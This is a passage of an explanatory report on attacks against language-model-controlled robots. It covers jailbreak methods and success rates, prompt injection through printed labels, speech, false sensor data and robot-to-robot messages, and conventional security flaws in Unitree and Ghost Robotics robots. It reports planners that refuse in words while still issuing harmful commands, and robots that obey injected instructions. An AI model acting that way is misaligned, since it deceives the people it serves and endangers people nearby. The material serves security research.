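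The planner in their system returns a structured reply containing a sentence for the user and a list of function calls for the robot. In one exchange, GPT-3.5 apologised and declined in the sentence, but included the harmful movement in the function calls. The software that controls the arm acts on the function calls, so the refusal does not affect what the arm does.

The same model writes the robot's verbal reply and its action commands, and nothing ensures that they agree, so it can refuse a request in words while still issuing the commands. Zhang and colleagues call this problem *safety misalignment*, and their attack provokes it by requiring a complete structured reply. They suggest that safety training consists mostly of ordinary language, so a model learns to refuse in sentences but is less careful with text that looks like code. This seems plausible, although the experiments measure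 how often the problem occurs, not what causes it.

Something similar happened with the Go2. In one example that Robey and colleagues published, the model's reply ends with an assurance to the user that this is only a film scene, but the robot still ran the code.

*BadRobot* includes two other attacks. A *contextual jailbreak* gives the model a role in which harmful behaviour seems appropriate. *Conceptual deception* rewords the request to describe the movement without naming the harm, and the model fails to recognise the consequence. The table below gives the percentage of requests that led each model to produce a harmful action, averaged over all categories.

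| Model | Direct request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models, resisted the attacks best, but low attack success rates for pornography and illegal activity reduce its averages. For physical harm, which matters most in a robot, the three attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 72% to 78% of cases.

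Zhang and colleagues also tried 100 existing jailbreak prompts for chatbots. Direct requests succeeded 25% of the time, but requests using these prompts succeeded only 1% to 14% of the time, depending on the type of prompt. The prompts often conflicted with the system prompt, so the model accepted the harmful instructions but no longer acted as a robot's controller. This fits PAIR's poor results on the Jackal. It also means a robot's resistance to well-known chatbot jailbreaks is weak evidence of its safety.

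For the physical test, the researchers used arms from Universal Robots and Elephant Robotics with GPT-4-turbo as the planner, and spoke their requests aloud. They tried five requests from each of seven categories. The arms carried out 22.85% of the direct requests and, on average, 68.57% of those using an attack. The attacks were slightly less effective on real arms than in the digital tests. The researchers assembled this system themselves, so it is closer to the Jackal than to the Go2, which came with its planner. They also list several conditions for real harm, including access to the robot and a dangerous object within its reach.

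In conceptual deception, the wording of a request changes but the physical result stays the same, which supports the argument that harm depends on context. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulation and on a physical robot arm that steps which look harmless one at a time can add up to harm. A planner may therefore need to consider several steps together to detect the harm.

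### Do the attacks work on newer models?

A search found no repeats of the Go2 and Jackal trials with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that tested RoboPAIR and the *BadRobot* attacks without a physical robot.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a preview of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the model that Spot uses for inspections. The test used still images from six collections, each with a harmful and a harmless instruction that a robot in the scene could carry out. The model had to answer "okay" or "deny", and an attack succeeded if it accepted the harmful instruction. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without any added defence.

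| Image collection | Direct request | RoboPAIR | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (handling objects) | 3% | 17% | 37% |
| Robo2VLM (questions about robot scenes) | 1% | 25% | 29% |
| RH20T (tasks involving contact) | 35% | 69% | 99% |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 1% | 70% | 98% |
| RoboVQA (longer tasks) | 25% | 78% | 96% |
| RJB-Instructions (written for the benchmark) | 4% | 81% | 94% |

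RoboPAIR still worked on a model from 2026, though less reliably than on the three systems from 2024. Its success depended heavily on the scenes, and rates differed so much between collections that quoting a single rate for a model would be misleading. Yeke and colleagues also tested newer small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rejected 96% to 98% of the harmful instructions, but only with direct requests. Such results are weak evidence of resistance to attack, because Gemini also rejected almost all direct requests about driving, yet accepted 70% of them after RoboPAIR had reworded them.

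The contextual jailbreak succeeded in 1% to 47% of cases and safety misalignment in 1% to 30%, both well below conceptual deception. Newer models may be better at recognising role-play. The low figure for safety misalignment is harder to interpret, because a model that can only answer "okay" or "deny" produces no separate list of actions that could contradict its answer. The test could therefore miss the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues described.

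The high figures for conceptual deception also need caution, because a planner can accept a reworded instruction without causing harm, and a rewording that hides the purpose well enough may no longer fully convey it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly checks this by letting the planner act in a simulated home and observing the results.

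The simulated-home test used 300 dangerous household instructions, involving risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, with GPT-4o as the planner. Where possible, a program compared the final state of the simulated objects with the state that the harmful instruction aimed for. In the other cases, GPT-4o judged the sequence of actions. Without any guardrail, the contextual jailbreak caused the harmful outcome in 55.29% of attempts, RoboPAIR in 49.66%, safety misalignment in 48.12% and conceptual deception in 32.43%. Conceptual deception had won acceptance most often in the test with still images, but it caused harm least often in the simulated home. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the reversal suggests that acceptance rates alone can be misleading.

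GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it was an old model when it was tested. Wang and colleagues also ran the experiments with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025, and report largely similar trends.

Some of the attacks probably failed because the planner wasn't capable enough. With no attack and no guardrail, the GPT-4o planner completed only 64.77% of harmless household tasks. A more capable planner that refused no more often would probably complete more tasks, both harmless and harmful.

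## Can someone who never gives the robot a command still steer it?

In experiments, researchers have steered robots without giving them commands, using printed labels, recorded speech, false range readings and messages from other robots. All of these can carry prompt injection. Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Two of the experiments below used physical robots, and none attacked a robot running the planner its maker sells with it.

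### Why a planner confuses observations with orders

The planner's input includes the owner's request, what the sensors perceive and, in the feedback loop from the survey by Huang and colleagues, the results of earlier actions. The robot's software typically pastes all this into one prompt, with labels that are themselves just text. Training makes a model more likely to follow some parts of a prompt than others, but nothing prevents it from following a sentence from the camera as if it were a command. A conventional program can store the owner's request and the camera text separately and act only on the request.

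Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a hospital robot delivering medicine to a particular nurse station. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice that redirects all deliveries to another station. The notice may be genuine, out of date or malicious, and the robot can't tell which from the wording. Safety training is little help, because there is nothing harmful about driving to another station. A collision check would also allow the trip.

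A planner that ignored all text in its surroundings would avoid this problem, but it would also ignore a sign about a broken lift. A better planner would keep a reliable record of where each sentence came from and what that source may change. AuthGuard-R, the defence in the paper's title, does roughly this. Without such a record, even fairly recent models can perform poorly. In 240 trials, planners using Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B followed an injected change of mission 109 times. The trials tested only the planning stage, and no robot carried out the plans, even in simulation.

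### Printed text

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes attacks through signs and posters as "environmental indirect prompt injection". Researchers there developed a method called CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"). According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, CHAI searches systematically for effective wording and places the result in the robot's visual input, for example on a sign. An attacker can therefore do the trial and error beforehand and leave only the finished sign at the scene.

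Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested much simpler wording on five language models. The robot was a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled machine for research and teaching, simulated in Gazebo. It ran on ROS 2, widely used open robotics software that passes messages over DDS. A text-recognition program reads a label in the camera image and sends the text to the language model. The model chooses a zone, and conventional software drives the robot towards it. The normal label sends the robot to zone A, and an attack succeeds if the robot heads for zone B instead.

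Dorzhiev compared three kinds of attack label. The first openly tells the model to ignore its instructions, the second presents the new destination as a system message on a new line, and the third puts the destination between markers that imitate the formatting of a model's instructions. The table shows how often each label worked in 100 runs.

| Model | Open override | False system message | Imitation markers |
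|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Gemma, with about 4 billion parameters, and the larger Llama, with 70 billion, both followed every attack label. Dorzhiev suspects that the two resistant models learned to recognise common override phrases in training, though the experiment doesn't test this. If so, their resistance is shallow, because the same models always followed the other two labels.

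Dorzhiev used the same label in all 100 runs, with the model's randomness setting at zero, so most cells show only that one text reliably works or reliably fails. Running twenty different texts five times each would give better evidence of how a model handles injection in general. Slow servers also affected the 61% figure for DeepSeek, which missed the eight-second time limit in 15% of these runs. Dorzhiev counted those runs as failed attacks. Among the runs with an answer, the attack success rate was 61/85, or about 72%.

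A more basic problem with treating this as a test of strangers' signs is that the simulated robot gets even its legitimate destination from the label, so someone who can replace the label could simply write the other zone on it. The experiment shows that models often obey the later or more official-looking part of a text, but not how often they would let a sign override a separate request from the owner. The text-recognition test also used computer-generated images rather than photographs of real labels, and Dorzhiev reports that a planned camera test was only partly implemented.

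At the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, VicOne, a company that split off from the security firm Trend Micro in 2022, used a printed flyer to change the behavior of a physical robot dog with a camera. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* described the stage demonstration in June 2026. VicOne's researchers had trained the dog's vision-language-action model themselves. The dog took up a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and traced a heart with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher then held a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had large, bold words about combat among its ordinary text, and the dog raised its paw to punch.

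This shows that printed words can change a physical robot's movement, but it is weak evidence about robots on sale. The model had learned to link fighting imagery with punching, so words about fighting may have led it to misclassify the scene as the boxer, without treating the flyer as an order. The flyer also covered part of the other picture. A flyer with neutral text would have helped distinguish these explanations, but iThome mentions no such comparison and no number of trials.

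VicOne also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells security for cars and robots, and in announcing a hacking contest with simulated robots, it said prompt injection "can become a physical-action" problem. A vendor can choose the model, pictures and flyer that work best on stage, though this doesn't make the demonstration false.

### Speech from someone nearby

Dorzhiev also tried the attack labels as speech. A text-to-speech program read them out, and OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, transcribed the recordings. DeepSeek received each transcript 30 times. The simulated robot went to the wrong zone in 89 of 90 runs, and the other run timed out. Whisper garbled the imitation markers so badly that its word error rate was 92%, but the destination came through clearly enough for DeepSeek to act on it, so the markers were evidently not essential. The recordings were not played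 across a room, so the test did not measure the effect of distance or background noise.

An attacker may be able to stop the robot without giving it a new destination. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied short false warnings and calls to halt, such as a hidden loudspeaker might play. A *denial-of-service* attack makes a system unavailable, usually by flooding it with traffic. In the semantic version, the meaning of the words makes the robot stop. The attacker doesn't have to jailbreak the model, because it is behaving much as its makers would want in a real emergency.

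The experiment simulated a household robot's decisions. Each of four models received a computer-generated picture of a home, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech, then chose one of 25 actions modelled on the Go2's system prompt. In some trials, the researchers inserted a false warning into the transcript. Without a false warning, the models stopped in less than 0.5% of cases. When there was a false warning and the system prompt treated audio as trustworthy, they stopped in 10% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. For the five most effective phrases, the range was 45% to 84%.

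Using several different warnings worked much better than repeating one. For each of the six most effective phrases, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot stopped.

| Injected speech | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 74% | 65% | 38% | 70% |
| The same phrase twice | 75% | 69% | 36% | 46% |
| Two different phrases | 78% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
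| The same phrase three times | 80% | 59% | 29% | 43% |
| Three different phrases | 98% | 96% | 79% | 90% |

Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. This would be sensible if the warnings came from different people or sensors, but the transcript doesn't show that one loudspeaker produced them all. The models' written reasoning fits this hypothesis. When the models stopped after different phrases, 63% of their explanations mentioned at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46% when they stopped after repeated phrases.

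They also argue that warnings work better when the camera can't disprove them. Averaged over all models and system prompts, a false report of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, and a false report of a spill in 2.4%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a gas leak is just as invisible as a hot motor, and the gas warning worked in only 3.8% of trials.

Safety training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the stopping. The researchers also tested a version of Qwen whose weights had been altered to remove much of its safety training. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. An ordinary tendency to follow instructions may be enough to explain the behavior.

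As a defense, Steinberg and Gal told the models to distrust what they heard, which cut the average stop rate for the five most effective phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%. But all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen also kept interrupting its work to acknowledge the warnings it had been told to ignore. If these interruptions and false alarms to the owner are counted, the attack disrupted Qwen in 98% of trials. Much of this disruption came from the new prompt, since the rate was only 31.5 percentage points higher than in trials without a false warning.

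Separating the owner's commands from other speech looks more promising. When the owner's requests arrived as typed text and only nearby speech went into the transcript, the false warnings worked at most about a third as often as in the most vulnerable arrangement. This is consistent with mixing the sources being part of the problem. However, the paper's discussion contradicts this setup by describing the attack in this condition as arriving in the owner's text, so the result needs confirmation.

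Anyone close enough to stop a robot by playing a recording could also stand in its way or, as Steinberg and Gal acknowledge, unplug it. The attack becomes more worrying if someone tampers with a speech-recognition service that many robots share, because one false transcript could then halt a whole fleet. The researchers didn't test this or play any sound to a physical robot. Their results also don't transfer directly to the Go2, even though they borrowed its action list. On the Go2 that Robey and colleagues tested, the owner spoke into a phone app, so sound from a loudspeaker beside the robot might never have reached the planner.

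### False sensor readings and forged instructions

An attacker can mislead a planner without writing any text. Many robots carry a *LiDAR*, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. In another of Dorzhiev's experiments, a program sorts 360 distance readings into eight directions, describes in words whether each direction is clear, and puts the description in the system prompt. The attacker sends false readings ten times a second, and the robot's software turns them into a false description.

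Dorzhiev invented three patterns of obstacles and tested each 30 times with DeepSeek. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when seven directions appeared blocked but the way ahead was clear. All 90 runs succeeded. For this experiment, Dorzhiev published the readings directly, without a live sensor feed from the simulator.

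The perfect score is unsurprising, because a conventional robot would also stop if its only distance sensor reported obstacles all around. The case with a clear path ahead is more interesting, because the planner gave up a route its own data showed was open. In all three cases, DeepSeek accepted the description without checking it against another sensor or earlier readings.

The attacker must also be able to publish DDS messages inside the robot's system, and with the usual unsecured settings, that access would let them send motor commands directly. False readings are therefore useful mainly for concealment. The robot's logs would show an obstacle and a reasonable response to it, so an investigator might blame a faulty sensor.

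In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that alter the owner's instructions before they reach the planner. Their robot used GPT-4o to look for a red can in the simulator EyeSim. At each step, GPT-4o received a camera image, a LiDAR map, the human instruction and a record of the previous step. The researchers replaced between 30% and 100% of the instructions. Some replacements were destructive, such as an order to drive into an obstacle. Others, which the researchers call *goal hijacking*, sounded like reasonable advice about avoiding obstacles but steered the robot away from the can.

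They scored each mission between 0 and 1. A completed trial scores 1. For an incomplete trial with *s* steps out of a possible *S*, the score is

0.6 × s/S if time ran out, and 0.3 × s/S if the system broke off the trial.

Without defences, the average score was 0.50 with no attack, 0.22 with openly destructive instructions and 0.13 with goal hijacking. A robot that wanders for longer before running out of time gets a higher score, so these are not success rates. GPT-4o flagged about a quarter of the destructive instructions as attacks but none of the goal hijacks. A goal hijack, like the notice in the hospital, contains no request that looks dangerous.

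Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test in a laboratory with a Pioneer, a wheeled research robot, which had to find a recycling bin among foam blocks. Without defences, it scored 0.36 under destructive instructions and 0.25 under goal hijacking. The two attacks ranked the same way in the simulation. The researchers give no score for the Pioneer without an attack, so the size of the damage is unknown, and they used only one fixed layout. The false text also arrived in the field for human instructions, where the planner would be expected to treat it as an order, so the experiment is closer to impersonating the owner than to putting up a misleading sign.

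### From one robot to its team

Robots that work together may send each other messages in ordinary language, and their planners read these too. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such teams in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The attacker talks to only one robot and jailbreaks it, and the other robots receive messages only from their teammates.

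The attacker first gets one robot to accept a made-up rule for coordinating the team. That robot passes the rule to others, and each robot that accepts it can spread it further. Once the rule has spread, the attacker uses it to trigger harmful actions in stages. In the three scenarios, warehouse robots left their patrol zones, hospital robots misused their cameras, and an escort lost control of dangerous cargo. Unlike a worm that exploits a Bluetooth flaw, the attack changes none of the robots' software.

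The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The first robot directly triggered 320 of them, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5%. In 44% of the events, the harmful influence had passed through at least three hops between robots, and in 10% at least five. Guarding only the robot that talks to the public would therefore leave the other robots exposed if an attack on that robot succeeded.

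Two scores from this study are easy to misread. The first robot's *obedience* is

O = (instructions accepted and carried out) / (instructions accepted).

This score ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. It excludes instructions that the robot refused, so 1.00 doesn't mean that the attacker always succeeded. *Infectiousness* measures how many of the possible harmful stages the other robots reached, with more weight for influence that travelled through several robots. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.90, but 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the robots were compromised.

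Using a newer model didn't solve the problem. In the warehouse scenario, GPT-5.1 got a perfect security score on a test adapted from *BadRobot*, but its infectiousness was still 0.62, compared with 0.69 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Huang and colleagues conclude that a robot's resistance to direct attacks is a poor guide to how far harmful instructions spread once they enter the team's messages. A plausible reason is that a teammate's message looks like normal coordination, and robots that distrusted every message could hardly cooperate.

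## Which flaws lie outside the language model?

Most attacks so far depend on how a language model responds, so their success varies with the model and the wording. Flaws in the conventional software around the model are more predictable, because a program that lacks a check fails the same way every time. They can also give an attacker access to much more than the functions on the planner's list. Independent researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found many of the known flaws in Unitree's robots.

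### Remote service: the CloudSail tunnel in the Go1

Unitree's Go1 robot dog preceded the Go2. According to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*, all three variants, priced from $2,500 for the Air to $8,500 for the Edu, contained the same remote-access program. Whenever the robot started, the program connected it to CloudSail, a Chinese service for remote access to industrial machines. Unitree didn't mention the program in the robot's documentation or ask owners to agree to it.

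Home routers usually block connections from outside, but CloudSail gets around this by having the robot open the connection from inside the network. Using the connection from the other end required a valid *API key*, a secret code that one program sends another to gain access. AHA!'s advisory *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) reports that anyone with a key could take complete control of the dog from anywhere on the internet and use it to reach other devices on its owner's network. AHA! is a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, that also assigns CVE numbers.

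Full control also required logging in to the robot's Raspberry Pi, a small computer that helps control it. This was easy because Unitree had kept the computer's well-known default username and password. heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* notes that owners can't easily change the password because some of the robot's own scripts rely on it.

Sources disagree about how serious the flaw was. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* calls it critical, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 6.6, which is medium severity. AHA! gave a tentative score of 6.1, but this seems to be a mistake, because applying the CVSS formula to AHA!'s own ratings also gives 6.6.

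The disagreement is mostly about the key. The score of 6.6 is based on the assumptions that having the key is a high privilege and that the attack is difficult. Without those assumptions, the flaw would score 9.8. Axios reports that anyone who found a public web interface could see where Go1 robots were and watch live video without logging in, which doesn't fit a rating based on a well-guarded secret. Unitree also says that hackers obtained the key. A medium score may be reasonable while only the maker has the key, but it is too low once others have it.

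The word "backdoor" is also disputed. AHA! and NVD's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, both use it and classify the flaw as "hidden functionality", which means that the product does something its documentation doesn't disclose. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee of the US House of Representatives, told Axios that the breach was intentional. Makris said he couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to enable surveillance or had simply designed the system badly. Unitree blamed the hackers and said that many robots have such a service.

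The evidence clearly supports the term "backdoor" in the sense of an undisclosed way in. It doesn't establish intent, because a maintenance tool that nobody thought to document would look the same to an outsider. But Unitree's account doesn't explain why it didn't tell owners.

Unitree has since revoked the key and says it has shut down the service. AHA! still advises owners to disable the program on the robot, because a new key would reopen the connection. Unitree has discontinued the Go1 and says later models don't use the service. CVELogic's *unitree go1_firmware CVE Vulnerabilities (3)* lists two more flaws in the Go1: login details stored as plain text (CVE-2025-45466) and an insecure check on firmware updates (CVE-2025-45467).

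### Bluetooth set-up: UniPwn

In September 2025, Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov published UniPwn, an attack that combines several flaws in how Unitree's robots receive their Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth. Anyone within Bluetooth range can use it to gain root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains how an attacker can combine the flaws. The robot encrypts its Bluetooth messages, but Unitree built the same key into every robot, so someone who extracts it from one can use it on all of them. The robot authorises any sender who supplies a fixed word, which is also the same on every robot. It then passes the Wi-Fi name and password, unchecked, to a script that runs as root, so an attacker can enter text that the operating system treats as a command.

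This last error is called *command injection*. It resembles prompt injection, but programmers have known for decades how to prevent it, by passing such text in a form that the operating system can't interpret as a command. No equally reliable method exists for preventing prompt injection in a language model.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores for the four flaws in *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), *CVE-2025-60251* (2025), *CVE-2025-60017* (2025) and *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

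| CVE | Error class | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-60250 | Shared key built into the software | 4.7 |
| CVE-2025-60251 | Missing authentication | 5.0 |
| CVE-2025-60017 | Command injection through one Wi-Fi script | 8.2 |
| CVE-2025-35027 | Command injection through a second Wi-Fi script | 7.3 |

The separate scores understate what the attack can do. The score of 7.3 assumes the attacker already has some privileges on the robot, which AHA! itself calls "somewhat misleading" because the first two flaws remove this obstacle. The score also assumes the attack can't make the robot unavailable, although the researchers' published demonstration restarts it. Without these two assumptions, the CVSS formula gives 8.8. A maker that fixed flaws in order of their scores might leave the shared key until last, even though that key gives strangers access to the robot.

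The researchers call UniPwn *wormable*, meaning that one compromised robot could compromise others without human help. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), they describe a robot that scans for others within Bluetooth range and takes them over. According to Makris, an attacker could also hide a program in the robot's start-up routine to send out data and block new firmware. AHA! imagines an attacker taking over a robot that police have sent to a hostage situation and walking it back towards the other robots. Makris was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who had begun testing a Go2.

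Neither IEEE Spectrum nor AHA! reports a test in which one robot infected another. Such an infection is still plausible, because a compromised robot has the radio and computing power that the attack needs. How far a worm would spread depends on how often vulnerable robots come within Bluetooth range of each other, so a household with one Go2 is in less danger than a laboratory or warehouse with twenty.

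According to NVD, Unitree's dogs and humanoids share code derived from the software of the MIT Cheetah, a four-legged research robot, and the Go2 and G1 represent the two main branches of that code. Unitree could have added the Wi-Fi set-up later, so the error did not necessarily come from MIT. INCIBE lists the Go2 and B2 as vulnerable up to firmware version 1.1.8, and the G1 and H1 up to version 1.4.4.

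It is unclear whether Unitree has fixed UniPwn. On 29 September 2025, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. About a week later, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw. Entry *PT-2025-39519* in the vulnerability database of Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, also lists no corrected version.

Two later reports give mixed evidence on whether Unitree has fixed these flaws. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) summarises a video in which Benn Jordan could still run commands on a robot dog through the Wi-Fi password field. But the article names neither the model nor the firmware version, and its only CVE number is for the CloudSail flaw. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes UniBLEed, a later Bluetooth attack on the G1 in which the attacker first had to get the robot's key from Unitree's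 cloud. Unitree therefore seems to have replaced the shared Bluetooth key on the G1, though this doesn't show that it did the same on its dogs.

### Messaging and the phone app: two flaws in the Go2

In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and another researcher bought a Go2 and found two more ways to gain root access. They found the first flaw two days after the robot arrived and the second four days later. A community of hobbyists who had already worked out much of the robot's software helped them. To get inside, they installed an older firmware version on which UniPwn worked, so someone with physical access to the robot may be able to undo a security update.

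Both flaws involve a feature for beginners that lets an owner build a program in the Go2 app from visual blocks, each of which stands for an action. The app turns the blocks into Python code and sends it to the robot. The owner can then start the program with a button on the handheld controller. The robot runs the program as root, which gives it unrestricted control of the operating system, more access than a short dance routine is likely to need.

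The first flaw, CVE-2026-27509, is in the robot's use of DDS. The part of the software that receives new programs doesn't check who sent them. Someone on the same network can store a program on the robot and assign it to a button, and the program runs when the owner presses that button. The assignment survives a restart. NVD lists the flaw in versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 and in the EDU edition of version 1.1.11. The error class is missing authentication, and the CVSS score calculated from the record's ratings is 8.0.

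The second flaw, CVE-2026-27510, doesn't require the attacker to be on the robot's network. The Android app keeps the owner's programs in a database on the phone, and the robot runs the programs it receives without checking whether anyone has altered them. An attacker with access to the phone can replace a harmless program with a malicious one. An attacker can also publish a malicious program in the app's community marketplace and wait for owners to import and run it.

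Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 9.6 and lists versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 as affected. The high score makes sense for attacks through the marketplace, because one program could reach robots anywhere, but it would be excessive if the attacker always had to get hold of the phone. The error class is insufficient verification of data authenticity, meaning the robot doesn't check where a program came from or whether it has been altered.

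Unitree told Laflamme that version 1.1.13 contained patches and that it would review marketplace programs more strictly. He doesn't report testing that version. He expects the messaging flaw to remain in the EDU edition, whose buyers need access to the robot's internal messages for their own software. Unitree therefore can't simply close the interface, as it did for ordinary customers in version 1.1.11. The need for access is a weaker reason for leaving out authentication, because the robot could in principle accept programs only from computers its owner has approved. Universities and companies that use the EDU edition should be careful about which devices share its network.

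### Firmware updates: one key for every robot

An attacker who has taken over a robot may lose control when the owner installs new firmware, but a flaw in how Unitree protects its updates could help the attacker stay in control. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that anyone with the right tools can open a Unitree firmware package, change it and close it again, and that the robot can't distinguish the result from an official update.

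The underlying error is that Unitree uses encryption to prove where an update package comes from. The encryption is symmetric, which means the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The robot must be able to decrypt its updates, so its software contains everything needed to work out the key. Someone who studies the software can then encrypt their own packages with that key. Each package also carries a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but a forger can calculate a new one for an altered package.

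A *digital signature* would solve this problem. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a different, public key. Someone who takes the robot apart finds only the public key, which can't produce signatures.

AHA! estimates the flaw's CVSS severity at 7.8. That rating assumes the attacker has local access and the help of a user, such as an owner who installs the altered package. As of February 2026, AHA! knew of no public method for getting such a package into the official update process without the owner noticing. The flaw is therefore less urgent than UniPwn for most owners, but it could make the effects of an attack such as UniPwn last longer. AHA! warns of hidden access that would survive later updates, and of firmware that permanently disables the robot. A company that buys a used Go2 or lends one out has more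 reason to worry, because a previous user may have had plenty of time alone with it.

The same flaw lets hobbyists inspect the firmware or write their own. If Unitree introduces signatures, it could lock out hobbyists as well as attackers, unless it gives owners an official way to install other software.

According to NVD, the flaw appears to affect all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026, and its record lists seven variants of the Go1 and Go2. AHA! published the flaw without telling Unitree first because of what it calls past hostility to such reports. Neither record lists a fixed version. A fix would have to arrive as an ordinary update, so robots whose owners never install it would still accept forged packages.

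### What the robot sends to its maker

Unitree's robots also send data to the company, which can worry an owner even without an outside attacker. The best measurements are of the G1. Mayoral-Vilches recorded its lasting connections to outside servers. Later, for *Cybersecurity AI*, he, Makris and Finisterre captured some of the data inside the robot before it was encrypted for transmission.

The ten-minute capture took place on 9 September 2025. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes, so the capture can contain only two or three reports. Each included the battery state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, memory and processor use, and a list of the services that were switched on.

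The paper also gives data rates for two connections, 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. These are puzzling, because a report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds amounts to only

4,600 × 8 / 300 ≈ 123 bits per second,

or less than one eight-thousandth of the higher rate. The figure of 1.03 megabits may describe a short burst, or the connection may have carried other data that the capture missed. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

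The paper describes the G1 as a "trojan horse" and a covert surveillance node. The researchers found that its microphones, camera and laser scanner publish their data inside the robot's messaging system, and that the robot has software for streaming video to a cloud service. This shows that the G1 could send such recordings to Unitree, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that sound, video or maps of the surroundings leave the robot.

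The danger from someone nearby is better established. The G1's internal messages are unencrypted, so another device on the same local network can receive the robot's sound and video without breaking into it.

Unitree's account partly matches the researchers' measurements. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company says that once a user authorises a connection, the robot sends only basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. The reports that the researchers captured contain mostly health data. Unitree and the researchers disagree about consent and about the servers, which the researchers describe as Chinese infrastructure. Both descriptions could be correct if a Chinese company runs the servers in Singapore. Unitree promised to improve how users manage permissions,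 but Pandaily doesn't report that it has done so.

These measurements come from the G1, so they don't show what a robot dog sends. A Go2 also contacts Unitree's servers and shares code with the G1, so it may well send similar status reports, but it has different sensors and services. The only claim about a dog comes from Posch, who mentions in a summary of Jordan's video that the robot sent suspicious traffic to Chinese servers when its software detected no observers. Posch doesn't say how much data there was, what it contained or how Jordan linked the traffic to the absence of observers. A ten-minute capture of a Go2's traffic, like the one from the G1, would be much stronger evidence.

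### A robot dog from another maker: the Vision 60

Although Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged robot built for armed forces and security teams rather than a cheap consumer product, its known flaws are just as basic as Unitree's.

ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) describes a flaw in the link between Ghost Robotics' robot and the tablet that controls it. In version 0.27.2, the link had neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker could record the tablet's commands, copy their format and send new ones from another computer, and the robot would obey them. Ghost Robotics based the link on MAVLink, a well-documented protocol, so the format would be easy to work out.

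The operator can connect to the robot over Wi-Fi or a mobile phone network. The flaw's severity score of 9.8 is consistent with a remote attack, though recording someone else's mobile traffic is much harder than recording unprotected Wi-Fi. It is unclear from the record whether Ghost Robotics has fixed the flaw.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) reported three more flaws, all in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. To exploit any of them, an attacker must be on the robot's Wi-Fi or the local network.

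| CVE | Error class | What the attacker gains | CVSS score |
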